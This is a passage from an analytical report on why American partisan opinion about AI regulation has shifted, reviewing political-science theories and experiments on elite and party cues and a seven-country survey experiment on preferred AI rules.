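- **Policy tools.** A study commission rarely divides the parties. Binding rules raise the question of how large government should be.
- **Stakeholders.** Both parties may trust an academic expert, while civil rights groups or technology executives can put one of them off.
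- **Placement.** A bill handled as insurance policy enters a different set of committees, lobbyists and habits from one handled as criminal justice.

Sponsors could avoid the triggers by choosing a less divisive policy area for their bill, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". This was easier while AI had no established lobby and neither party had a settled position on it.

The evidence for early agreement has two weaknesses. Only about 2% of the legislators responded to the survey. With roughly 65 respondents from each party, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 17 points on the gap between the parties, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The case studies covered only bills that passed, which tend to have attracted less opposition.

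The period these studies describe has ended. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. National politics in 2026 fits that account fairly well. Proposals now include government power to block a model's release, heads of AI companies have signed an accord with Trump, and data centres have tied AI to disputes over energy and the environment. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats using anxiety about AI to rally support for the next presidential election.

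### Party leaders, the president or a shallow divide

Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% to 51% by June 2025, more than a year before Mills and Curi described politicians trying out the message. If Democratic leaders took up the issue only recently, they can't have caused most of the rise. They were probably responding to their voters at least as much as leading them, although they may widen the gap between the parties from now on.

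Voters also have to know where a party stands before they can follow it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. By comparison, 43% agreed with the Republicans on crime and 29% with the Democrats. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on AI in a September New York Times/Siena poll, while AP-NORC found the Democrats two points ahead later that month. These opposite leads suggest that neither party has much of an advantage.

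Reaction to the president explains more, because it fits the speed and direction of the change in trust. It could also explain why Republicans warmed to AI companies as the companies' executives drew closer to Trump. But it doesn't fit opinion on data centres. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to building them locally rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, well beyond the margin of error of about eight points, even though Trump continued to support them. Among Democrats it rose from 57% to 69%. Republican voters evidently did not follow the president on projects that might affect their electricity bills.

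The president's party seems to strongly affect whom people trust with AI and to have less effect on which rules they want. In that sense the partisan divide is still shallow. A Democratic victory in 2028 would test this, because Republican confidence in the government as a regulator should then fall and Democratic confidence should recover.

These trends can't show why the gap changed, because too much else changed at the same time. Between Pew's 2023 and 2026 surveys, Trump replaced Biden, AI became far more capable, and companies built many more data centres. Differences in how exposed people's jobs are to AI might also explain the gap, without any influence from politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI. The economists Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats work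 in occupations more exposed to AI and use it in more of their tasks. The partisan gap in use disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation. The same might be true of worry, but they did not test this.

Bove (2026), in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*, likewise reported that the counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. This is weaker evidence, because every such county also contains many Republicans, and the exposed workers may be Republicans.

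Some of the change could also come from people switching parties. If the parties were equal in size and nobody changed their mind about AI, a tenth of each party's supporters would have had to switch to the other party between 2023 and 2026 to produce Pew's figures. Every Republican who left would have had to be more concerned than excited, and every Democrat who left would have had to be the opposite. Switching that widespread and that closely tied to opinion of AI is very unlikely, so many people must have changed their minds. Finding out why would require interviewing the same people before and after a change of president, or running an experiment that varies what people hear from party leaders.

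## Theories of why elites lead on national security

Voters may have changed their views of AI because of what party leaders said or because of what they saw for themselves. Political scientists have debated the same question about war and diplomacy for about a century. Some of their theories concern how elites shape public opinion, and others concern why officials can often make decisions regardless of it. If elites shape opinion, the majorities for AI regulation could fade once party leaders campaign against it. Those majorities could also last for years without affecting policy if officials don't need public support.

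### The case against public opinion

In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary people were too busy earning a living to follow foreign affairs, and that their mental pictures of the world bore little resemblance to events abroad. By 1955 he thought the public was dangerous as well as ignorant, because it had forced governments to act too late and had been too pacifist in peacetime and too warlike in wartime. Gabriel Almond, who had studied answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, similarly told an audience at the National War College in 1956 that the public was often apathetic when it should be concerned and "panicky when it should be calm".

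By the mid-1960s, most scholars believed that public opinion on foreign affairs was volatile, lacked structure, and had little effect on policy. Holsti (1992), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, called this view the "Almond-Lippmann consensus". The third belief makes the volatility less worrying, because opinion that has little effect on policy can do little harm.

The best-known evidence that opinions lacked structure came from the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964. He found that people's answers in 1956 only modestly predicted their answers two years later. Their answers on one issue also poorly predicted their answers on others, whereas the views of candidates for Congress were much more closely related across issues. He concluded that much of what pollsters recorded was non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no real opinion on the issue.

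Later researchers argued that Converse had blamed people for faults in the questions. Someone with a settled view may read a vague question differently the second time, or waver between two neighbouring answers. Let k be a question's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. Then

observed correlation = k × true correlation

If k is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 is measured as 0.4. Holsti reported that studies correcting for this kind of error found people's views on foreign policy as stable as their views on domestic policy. But the correction assumes that answers vary because of the question, not because people's views change, and that assumption is disputed.

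### Evidence of a sensible public

The Vietnam War made many scholars doubt that officials knew better than the public. Lippmann himself came to think the public was more enlightened about the war than the Johnson administration was.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro then assembled more than 6,000 poll questions dating back to the 1930s. Aldrich and colleagues report that pollsters had asked 425 of the foreign policy questions at least twice between 1935 and 1982. Opinion varied by six points or less on 51% of these, and by less than ten points on another 22%. When opinion changed quickly, the change usually followed a war, a crisis or another event that a sensible person would take into account.

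Poll totals can be stable, however, even when individuals' answers are not. Suppose that 30% of respondents hold firm views and favour a policy by 70 to 30, while everyone else guesses at random. Every poll would show about 56% in favour, a majority on the same side as the firm views, even though most of the answers were guesses. Page and Shapiro can therefore be right about the public as a whole while Converse is right about most of its members.

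In their 2006 working paper *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, Page and Jacobs used this cancelling of random errors to argue for listening to the public. They noted that errors cancel only if people make them independently. If half of the guessers in the example instead followed a president who opposed the policy, support would fall to 38.5%. A majority would then appear to oppose a policy that most people with firm views supported.

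Other findings are harder to attribute to chance or loyalty. Bruce Jentleson found that after Vietnam, Americans were much more willing to support force to restrain another country's foreign policy than to change its government. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley found that people derived their views on specific policies from a few general attitudes, such as how strongly they favoured military strength. People can apply such attitudes consistently while knowing very little. Miroslav Nincic found that the public wanted conciliation towards the Soviet Union under the hawkish Ronald Reagan and more firmness under Jimmy Carter. People who followed the president would have wanted the opposite, although some may have been following the president's critics.

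None of these researchers found that the public was well informed. According to Holsti, even the 1991 Gulf War, which Americans could watch live on television, raised their knowledge of international affairs only slightly.

### Zaller's model of how opinions form

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how individuals can waver while public opinion as a whole moves in an orderly way. In Zaller's model, people receive messages from politicians, officials and experts, usually through the news. People who pay more attention to politics receive more of these messages.

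People then accept or resist each message. To resist one, they have to notice that it conflicts with their values or their party, which attentive people are better at doing. Inattentive people accept most of what reaches them, even when the messages contradict one another. Each accepted message becomes a "consideration", a reason for favouring or opposing something. People answer a pollster's question from whichever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

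Suppose someone has accepted six reasons for slowing AI down and four for speeding it up. If one of these reasons comes to mind at random each time they are asked, they will favour slowing down 60% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). They do lean towards slowing down, and a poll of many such people would show it, although Converse would have interpreted their inconsistent answers as a non-attitude. The model also accounts for the effects of wording, since a question that mentions China will bring different reasons to mind from one that mentions children.

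The probability that a message changes someone's opinion is the probability of receiving it multiplied by the probability of accepting it once received:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept | receive)

Political awareness makes people more likely to receive a message. It also makes them less likely to accept it, at least when their own party's leaders oppose it. The table gives invented numbers for a president's message to voters of the other party, first when their own leaders oppose it and then when nobody prominent does.

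| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it if own leaders oppose it | Share who change | Chance of accepting it if no leaders oppose it | Share who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.8 | 40% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.8 | 72% |

When the leaders of the other party object, moderately aware people are the most likely to change their opinions, because the least aware seldom hear the message and the most aware hear it but usually reject it. If heavy news coverage raised the probability of hearing the message to 0.5 among the least aware and 0.8 among the moderately aware, 40% of the first group and 48% of the second would change their opinions, while the share of the most aware who did so could barely rise.

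The model is hard to test in full because researchers usually observe only the final change in opinion. A 30% change could come from 50% reception and 60% acceptance, or the reverse, so researchers have to infer reception and acceptance by comparing more and less aware people. In 1998, Zaller wrote that elites had less influence over the public than he had first claimed.

### When elites agree and when they split

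Adam Berinsky extended Zaller's ideas to public support for wars. According to *War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015), both scholars expect the attentive public to generally support government policy when elites are united, and expect people to follow their own party's leaders when elites disagree.

In the invented example, when elites agree, support rises steeply with awareness in both parties and reaches 72% among the most aware. When elites split, support still rises this way in the president's party but not in the other party, so the most aware voters should be the most divided. The gap between the parties is then zero among the least aware, 10 points in the middle group and 54 points among the most aware.

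Berinsky looked for these patterns in polls from several wars. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use a March 1943 poll to illustrate elite agreement. The poll asked whether the United States should take an active part in an international organisation after the war. The slides compare supporters and opponents of President Franklin Roosevelt at each level of political information, and present the result as evidence that both groups were hearing one side of the argument.

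MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War* quotes Berinsky as saying that public support for war mostly follows partisan and group conflict at home, though Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also affected it. Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* describes how he used data from the Second World War and the Iraq War to challenge many scholars' assumption that people weigh a war's benefits against its costs as casualties mount.

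The Iraq War is hard for the theory to explain. Hayes and Guardino, in *Influence from Abroad*, reported that Republicans and Democrats were more polarised when the war began than at the start of any other major conflict in modern American history. Yet few leading Democrats had spoken against it. Many Democrats may have opposed the war simply because a Republican president supported it. Hayes and Guardino's own explanation, according to a discussion at Good Authority, is that some Democrats and independents took their cues from foreign critics whose views American news organisations had reported widely. Either explanation may be correct, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if silence from one's own leaders, support from the other side's leader and criticism from abroad can all count as cues.

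More broadly, a Times Higher Education review of Berinsky's *In Time of War* accepted that public opinion closely tracks the positions of party leaders but questioned whether he had shown that the leaders were the cause. Leaders may follow their voters, or both may respond to the same events. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides raise the related possibility that arguments usually made about the public, such as aversion to casualties, apply to elites. Bad news from a war might then turn elites against it first and the public afterwards. In polls alone, the public would appear to be following elites, even though events had moved both.

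Party leaders still give unclear cues on AI, and half of adults agree with neither party. People whose party has no clear position have little reason to resist a persuasive message from either side. If the parties took clear, opposing positions, Zaller's model implies that voters who follow politics closely would divide first and many inattentive voters would barely change.

### Why officials can often act without the public

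Elites can also dominate policy without persuading anyone, partly because officials can keep information secret from voters and from one another. Saunders describes how President Lyndon Johnson misled J. William Fulbright, an ally in the Senate, during the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964 while seeking consensus for his Vietnam policy. Presidents can also choose who testifies to Congress, which leaves legislators dependent on the people they oversee for facts about a policy. Results from tests of AI models for weapons risks could raise the same problem.

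Legal authority gives the president another advantage. *Elizabeth Saunders' "The Insiders' Game"* (Karlin and Burrows 2026), a pair of reviews by a former Pentagon official and a former CIA analyst, cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy called in the leaders of Congress only after he had made his decision, to inform them rather than consult them. Presidential power over foreign policy has also grown over time, according to *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy* (Saunders 2022). In AI policy, the size of this advantage depends heavily on the measure. An administration can tighten or loosen controls on chip exports under existing law, but a general requirement to test models before release would probably need a new law. A president who opposes such a requirement has an easier task than one who wants it, because leaving the law unchanged doesn't require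 a vote in Congress.

Officials are freer from public opinion in a crisis, when they may have only hours or days to decide. The longer a decision takes, the more time Congress, pressure groups and journalists have to use public opinion to influence it. Holsti pointed out that researchers had studied crises disproportionately, so their case studies may exaggerate how free officials usually are. Most decisions about AI take months or years. Speed would matter in an emergency, such as a cyberattack by an AI system, but it is a poor reason for leaving the public out of debates about licensing or safety standards.

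Security policy often has small effects on each member of the public and large effects on a few organisations. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and give each of 260 million adults protection worth $25. The public would gain $6.5 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop the rule, while few adults would give up an afternoon to defend $25. Small groups also organise more easily. Neighbours of a planned data centre are an exception among the public, because each may have a lot to lose.

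Low salience makes it easier for elites to lead. Saunders notes that foreign policy generally matters little in elections, and that it is rational for busy people to ignore most of it and in effect delegate it to elites. In a survey that Karlin and Burrows cite, only 8% of respondents could correctly say how many combat troops the United States had in Iraq in 2012. Officials have little reason to fear how voters will react to a decision unless voters might find out about it.

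### Bargaining among insiders

Saunders argues that a president's main audience for decisions about war is usually a small group of legislators, senior officials and military leaders. They have different preferences from voters, each has far more power than a voter, and some know things that others don't. They are also few enough for a president to bargain with individually.

These insiders can punish a president directly. A senator can hold up an unrelated bill or a nominee, an official can carry out orders slowly, and a general can tell Congress that a war is going badly. Insiders can also set off what Saunders calls a "fire alarm", a public dispute that alerts voters who weren't paying attention. A president therefore has reasons to win them over with promotions, favours or changes to the policy. Speakers at a Brookings (2024) event on Saunders's later book, *The Insiders' Game*, discussed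 this kind of bargaining and noted that voters have much more limited tools.

Saunders examined the Vietnam War because public opinion should matter most in a major war. Johnson won the 1964 election by a landslide against a more hawkish opponent, and the public knew little about Vietnam. Early in 1965, his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, told him that it was "the year of minimum political risk". Johnson still escalated the war. Francis Bator, his deputy national security adviser, later explained that Johnson expected conservative Southern Democrats and Republicans to block his civil rights and social legislation if he looked weak on communism. The historian Fredrik Logevall disputes that Johnson had no choice, because many members of Congress in both parties opposed escalation, but agrees that Johnson worried about his domestic programme.

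Zaller, by contrast, thought the public constrained Johnson because he feared latent opinion, meaning the opinion voters might form later in response to what a president does. Voters in 1965 had few firm views on Vietnam, but they might have punished a president who lost it or one who fought a long war to keep it.

Saunders suggests a way to tell whether a president is responding to voters or to insiders. A president worried about the typical voter would build support among moderates and have less need to hide a middle-of-the-road policy from colleagues, whereas one bargaining with insiders would try to satisfy hawks and doves separately and keep each group from learning what the other had heard. Johnson's treatment of Fulbright fits the insider explanation better. But the two explanations overlap, since hawks in Congress were a threat to Johnson partly because they could turn voters against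 him.

Insiders sometimes restrain a president. Reagan sent Marines to Lebanon in 1982 without settling his advisers' dispute over the mission. His State Department and White House staff wanted deeper involvement, while the Defense Department resisted it. Karlin recounts that after a bombing killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Reagan's orders to expand the rules for using force. She considers the eventual withdrawal a good result but finds Weinberger's conduct worrying.

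In 2009 President Barack Obama sent 30,000 additional troops to Afghanistan, more than he had wanted. Saunders argues that he did so to keep the support of the military and of his defence secretary, Robert Gates. Burrows finds the compromise puzzling, because Obama's party controlled both houses of Congress and passed his health reform without Republican votes. Bator thought Johnson was protecting a domestic programme, but that motive explains little about Obama's decision.

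Saunders's theory concerns the use of force and applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy would require counting company executives as insiders, since they control the technology and know most about it. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies looks like a bargain between a president and insiders, because the companies accepted voluntary commitments while the president avoided a law. Insiders don't always get what they want, though, and Saunders stresses that their incentives change with their jobs and ambitions. Many Democratic senators who supported the Iraq War had serious doubts but thought a vote for it would help them run for president, so the apparent agreement among elites was partly based on a guess about voters.

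### Whether policy should be insulated from the public

Whether elites should lead is a separate question from whether they do. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist in international relations, thought successful diplomacy required a kind of reasoning that the public lacked. In his view, people saw foreign affairs as a contest of absolute good and evil and wanted quick results. Lippmann called for a stronger executive. The historian Thomas Bailey wondered whether presidents might have to deliberately mislead the public to conduct an effective foreign policy.

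Page and Jacobs reply that public opinion on foreign policy is stable, mostly consistent and able to change sensibly when the world changes. They point to officials' record from Vietnam to Iraq and argue that assuming officials know best is more dangerous than listening to the public. They hold that democracy requires officials to respond substantially to what citizens want. They acknowledge a rival tradition, associated with Edmund Burke and Joseph Schumpeter, in which officials use their own judgement and answer for it at the next election.

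Both sides would regard a lasting gap between the views of officials and citizens as a failure, either of responsiveness or of persuasion. Morgenthau wanted governments to persuade the public, because a policy without public support is hard to sustain.

The evidence goes against the claim that the public is moody but supports the claim that it knows little. This lack of knowledge is a stronger reason to leave some decisions to specialists than others. Few voters could judge whether a test has shown that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but they can judge how much risk they are willing to accept for faster progress, and expertise in engineering or diplomacy gives no one special authority on that question. The need for secrecy is likewise a stronger reason to withhold the details of a dangerous test than to exclude the public from deciding whether companies must test at all.

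Officials may also have less of an advantage on AI than on diplomacy. Much of the expertise is in private companies, whose leaders, unlike disinterested public servants, have money at stake.

### Limits on elite leadership

Elites' information advantage tends to shrink over time. A president's advantage is largest at the start of a crisis, before critics have gathered their own evidence. Matthew Baum and Philip Potter argue that leaders have reason to hide their blunders and that the public usually learns of them from people with independent access to the facts, above all opposition parties. According to Saunders, they find that democratic publics are better able to hold leaders accountable for wars where there are more opposition parties and strong, independent media. With only two major parties, the United States has fewer potential whistle-blowers of this kind than many European countries.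 However, users, researchers and company employees can reveal a great deal about commercial AI, though much less about classified military systems.

Persuasion also often fails. The political scientist John Mueller compares leaders' ideas to goods on a shelf, which people may or may not buy. According to a summary from Cato, the libertarian think tank where he is a senior fellow, he examined American reactions to the attacks of 11 September, the rise of the Islamic State in 2014 and the Iraq War. He concluded that the public was not easily manipulated on such prominent issues, and that leaders often did better by serving existing fears than by trying to change them. Fear of terrorism, for example, persisted for years, though one might have expected it to fade.

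Similarly, the Reagan administration ran a large public relations campaign for aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but Holsti reports that a majority of the public still opposed American military involvement in Central America. Such failures show that presidents can't create opinion at will. They are weaker evidence against Zaller's theory, which concerns elites in general, because a president's campaign may fail when other prominent people argue the opposite.

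Elected officials also anticipate what voters will think. In the summer of 1965, the diplomat George Ball warned Johnson's cabinet against escalation in Vietnam and produced a chart relating public opinion to American casualties in Korea. He predicted that the public would not support a long and inconclusive war. Johnson rejected the advice, so anticipating public opposition doesn't guarantee that it will influence policy.

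Public opinion may have mattered more during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy appeared ready to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Holsti attributes this largely to Kennedy's belief that the public would struggle to understand a refusal of such an even-handed offer. Yet Kennedy also wanted to keep the trade secret because he feared how Congress and the public would react. Because he kept the public out of the decision, researchers who looked only for public pressure would have found none, even though he was worried about the public's judgement.

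Finally, people learn about some things without much help from elites, and the classic example is the deaths of soldiers. Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell in proportion to the logarithm of casualties. An increase from 100 to 1,000 casualties reduced support as much as an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, so each early casualty had a far larger effect than each later one.

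Later researchers disagreed about whether people respond to the deaths themselves. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi think people tolerate casualties when they expect to win, Jentleson thinks it depends on what the war is for, and Eric Larson thinks it depends on whether elites at home are united. When elites are divided, Larson argues, even a few deaths can destroy support. Casualties may therefore give people a reason to reconsider a war, and cues from divided leaders may give them an alternative to support.

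Republicans have shifted against local AI data centres despite Trump's support for them, perhaps because direct experience outweighed their leader's cue. Most people have little except elite messages to inform their views on export licences and classified tests. An AI accident with many victims would be widely visible, but the public would still depend on experts and politicians to learn what caused it.

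## Experiments on party cues, framing and informed opinion

Randomised experiments can show whether a party leader changed anyone's mind, which ordinary polls can't. They have found that party leaders can change the opinions of many of their own supporters within a single survey. On some issues, though, experts of either party are just as persuasive, and on others hardly anything changes people's opinions. Most of these experiments concern foreign policy or older domestic disputes, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

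### What random assignment can show

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands. Suppose researchers tell 1,000 people, chosen by coin toss, that the president opposes mandatory testing of AI models, and tell another 1,000 nothing. The coin toss makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, earlier opinions and even traits that nobody measured. The estimated effect of the cue is then

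effect = share in favour among those who saw it − share in favour among those who did not

If 60% of the first group and 70% of the second favour testing, the estimated effect is −10 points, with a margin of error of about four. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance or to differences between the people in each group. The average could still combine opposite effects, such as a 25-point fall in support among Republicans and a five-point rise among Democrats.

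Because people answer moments after reading one message, the estimate can't show whether the effect would last or whether a reply from the president's opponents would cancel it. If the opponents' message alone would have raised support by ten points, support among people who heard both messages might not change at all.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. The group that sees no message in the survey has still been following the news, so when most people already know the president's position, repeating it changes little, even if he persuaded them long ago.

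### Cues from Trump

Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on some of the same issues, so researchers could attribute either position to him. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some respondents that Trump held the liberal position on a policy, others that he held the conservative one, and the rest nothing about his position. Many Republicans followed the liberal cue, which they should have ignored if they cared mainly about conservative principles. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him in either direction.

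In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2024) later tested whether people resist cues on issues they care about. They first asked respondents how much they cared about 15 policy areas. In a second interview, they asked the same people about 20 policies, including tariffs on Chinese goods and military action against North Korea, and randomly varied the Trump cue for each. About 1,100 people gave some 21,600 answers.

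In the article's online supplement, a liberal answer scores 1, a conservative answer −1 and "don't know" 0. The average score is therefore the share of liberal answers minus the share of conservative ones. The table shows how much each cue changed that difference, in percentage points.

| Respondents | Told that Trump held the liberal position | Told that Trump held the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
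| All | +8 | −8 |
| Republicans | +24 | −15 |
| Independents | +3 | −10 |
| Democrats | −2 | −1 |

A 24-point change in the lead would take only 12% of Republicans switching from the conservative answer to the liberal one, because each switch subtracts from one side and adds to the other. That is still a lot of people to move with one sentence, and they moved against their party's usual position.

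The liberal cue changed the lead by about 16 points among people who cared least about an issue and by about six among those who cared most. The first figure applies to few people, because respondents rated the issues 4.2 out of 5 for importance on average. The conservative cue's effect did not clearly weaken as people cared more about the issue.

Caring about an issue seems to have weakened the cue's effect less among Republicans than among other people. The supplement's coefficients imply that the liberal cue's effect on Republicans fell only from about 32 points on the issues they cared least about to 24 on those they cared most about, though both figures could be off by a few points because the coefficients are rounded. Even so, caring more about AI would probably not by itself stop many Republicans from following Trump on it.

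Disagreement within a party might do more to weaken its cues. Barber and Pope cite work by Agadjanian, who found that party cues were weaker when people received conflicting information from within the same party. Republican politicians disagree about AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, has attacked it as a threat to working people, which gives Republican voters a respectable reason to differ from Trump.

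### When experts can persuade people

Experts, like politicians, give cues. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested whether people respond to the content of expert advice or to the expert's party. They ran nine experiments on international issues in a 2012 survey, with about 2,000 respondents for all but one issue. Everyone read a short description of each issue. Some also read expert advice, which was the same whether the researchers attributed it to experts in general, to Democratic experts or to Republican experts.

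The table shows by how many percentage points each version raised agreement with the experts on six of the issues. "D" stands for Democratic respondents and "R" for Republican ones.

| Issue and expert view | Experts in general | Experts from respondent's own party | Experts from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's currency: do not retaliate | D +23, R +16 | D +16, R +20 | D +12, R +18 |
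| World Trade Organization: use its dispute process more | D +16, R +23 | D +20, R +34 | D +4, R +23 |
| Naval forces: move them towards China | D +7, R +9 | D +9, R +5 | D −1, R −6 |
| Syria: intervene | D +9, R +1 | D +5, R +7 | D +1, R +2 |
| Greenhouse gases: adopt tradable emission permits | D +1, R 0 | D 0, R +11 | D −11, R 0 |
| Iran: do not bomb its nuclear programme | D +3, R +5 | D +2, R +6 | D +7, R +3 |

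Most changes of seven points or less could be due to chance. Expert advice had larger effects on opinion about China's currency than about moving naval forces towards China. On currency, 68% of Republicans who read only the description wanted tariffs, compared with 47% of those who read advice from experts in general. Naming the experts' party made little further difference. On naval forces, neither party's supporters followed experts from the other party.

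Guisinger and Saunders explain the pattern by how many people already agreed with the experts before reading the advice and how divided the parties were. On China's currency, few people in either party agreed with the experts, so many could be persuaded and there was little partisan resistance. On emission permits, 59% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans already agreed. A Republican endorsement won over 11% of Republicans but drove away the same share of Democrats, which left overall support about the same.

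Syria was an exception, because the advice had little effect even though public opinion on the issue was neither close to the experts' view nor very partisan. The researchers repeated the experiment between 30 August and 4 September 2013, when American airstrikes on Syria seemed imminent, and again found effects close to zero. They suspect that people in both parties were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. Strong experience may therefore limit how much any expert can change opinion, as it seems to have limited Trump's influence on views of local data centres.

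If the same pattern holds for AI, experts of either party could sway opinion on specific safety rules, because Democrats and Republicans still largely agree on them. Most voters already support such rules, so experts have far more room to lower support than to raise it. The nine experiments used views that a substantial number of experts held, with some support in both parties, so a claim that many experts dispute might be less persuasive.

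### Cues from other citizens

In July 2014, leading Democrats and Republicans firmly backed Israel in its war with Hamas. But 29% of Democratic voters blamed Hamas for the violence and 26% blamed Israel, according to a Pew poll described in the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* In John Zaller's model, agreement among leaders should have produced more agreement among voters.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom‐Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, proposed that people also take cues from one another. In five experiments between 2014 and 2016, about 4,500 Americans read invented news articles about foreign policy debates, such as whether to increase American forces in Asia in response to a rising China. The researchers randomly varied which politicians supported the policy and whether most other survey respondents supported or opposed it.

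Support rose consistently when people read that others favoured a policy and fell when they read that others opposed it. The effect of politicians' positions depended on the issue and the reader, and Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought. This is consistent with Barber and Pope, since Trump's supporters could follow him while ignoring the rest of his party.

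Respondents' general outlook mattered more than either kind of cue. They judged each policy according to their views on using military force and on how large a role the United States should take in the world. The evidence that outlook caused these judgments is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the two cues, because researchers did not assign outlooks at random, and people who dislike military force may differ in other ways from those who favour it.

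These results suggest that polls can influence the opinions they measure. News that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast could help sustain that majority. But Kertzer and Zeitzoff's respondents learned of their peers' views during a survey, and people may pay less attention to a poll in the news.

Other research finds a larger role for elites. *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances* reports two experiments and groups each party's voters by how isolationist they are and how willing they are to use force. Cues from a respondent's own party influenced views of alliances in most of these groups. Elites may have more influence here because alliances are further from daily life than the question of sending troops.

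### A seven-country experiment on AI rules

Researchers have also used random assignment to find out which features of AI regulation people want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary randomly and independently. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice without having to ask respondents, who may not know.

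The online survey company Dynata interviewed 14,239 people in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features, with two versions of each:

- **Objective.** The rules would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Author.** Government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
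- **Level.** The rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short account of the benefits and risks. For warfare, the benefits included an advantage on the battlefield. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

If a feature made no difference, proposals with it would win half the time. Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. Government did better than firms, and international rules better than national ones, by only about three points each.

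These figures understate the preferences because many pairs offered no choice on a given feature. In about 43% of pairs, for instance, both proposals had the same objective. In the other 57%, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. By the same calculation, when a pair offered one of each, they preferred government to firms by about 53 to 47, and international to national rules by about the same margin.

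The preference for safety was almost the same for work, policing and warfare. Respondents had no clear preference about whether government or firms should write the rules for workplace AI, but they preferred government for policing and warfare. They also favoured international rules more strongly for military AI than for the other two uses. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this is because one country's military AI affects other countries.

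The averages conceal large differences between countries. The table also gives each country's average agreement, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.6 | Leans towards safety | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | Safety | Government | International |
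| United States | 5.4 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.3 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.3 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.1 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.8 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

The preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance in China and was borderline in India. Americans had no clear preference on international rules, which matches the near-even split that Fox News found in May 2026. The two countries with the strongest AI industries were the only two that did not favour international rules, which weakens the case for expecting public pressure to produce a treaty between them.

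People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety, while political ideology made no clear difference. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job put less weight on safety than others and preferred government over firms more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg call this group "elite", but few of its members would have unusual influence on policy. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

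The preference for safety is the most robust result. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but removing them changed little. The preference for government over firms is less robust. It was four points stronger when a topic came second in the survey than when it came first, and three points stronger when it came third. The average gap was only about three points, so people showed hardly any preference for government on the first topic they saw.

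Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, is badly out of line with what citizens want. Their American results support this on safety and the role of government, but not on international rules. Respondents also had to choose between two forms of regulation and could not reject both. Most importantly, no proposal came with the White House's main argument, that safety rules might let China get ahead, so the experiment can't show how well the preference for safety would hold up against it.

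*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment on identity, to run from August to November 2026 with 600 to 800 participants. Some would think about their economic group, others about their cultural group and the rest about neither. All would then answer questions about AI policy, including national security. The sample is small enough that the experiment could easily miss modest differences between the experimental groups, and it would not test messages about China or from party leaders.

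### Unsigned quotations and questions that name Trump

Some surveys look like tests of elite influence but lack the comparison needed to measure it. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Respondents saw unattributed quotations about AI from five prominent people, in random order.

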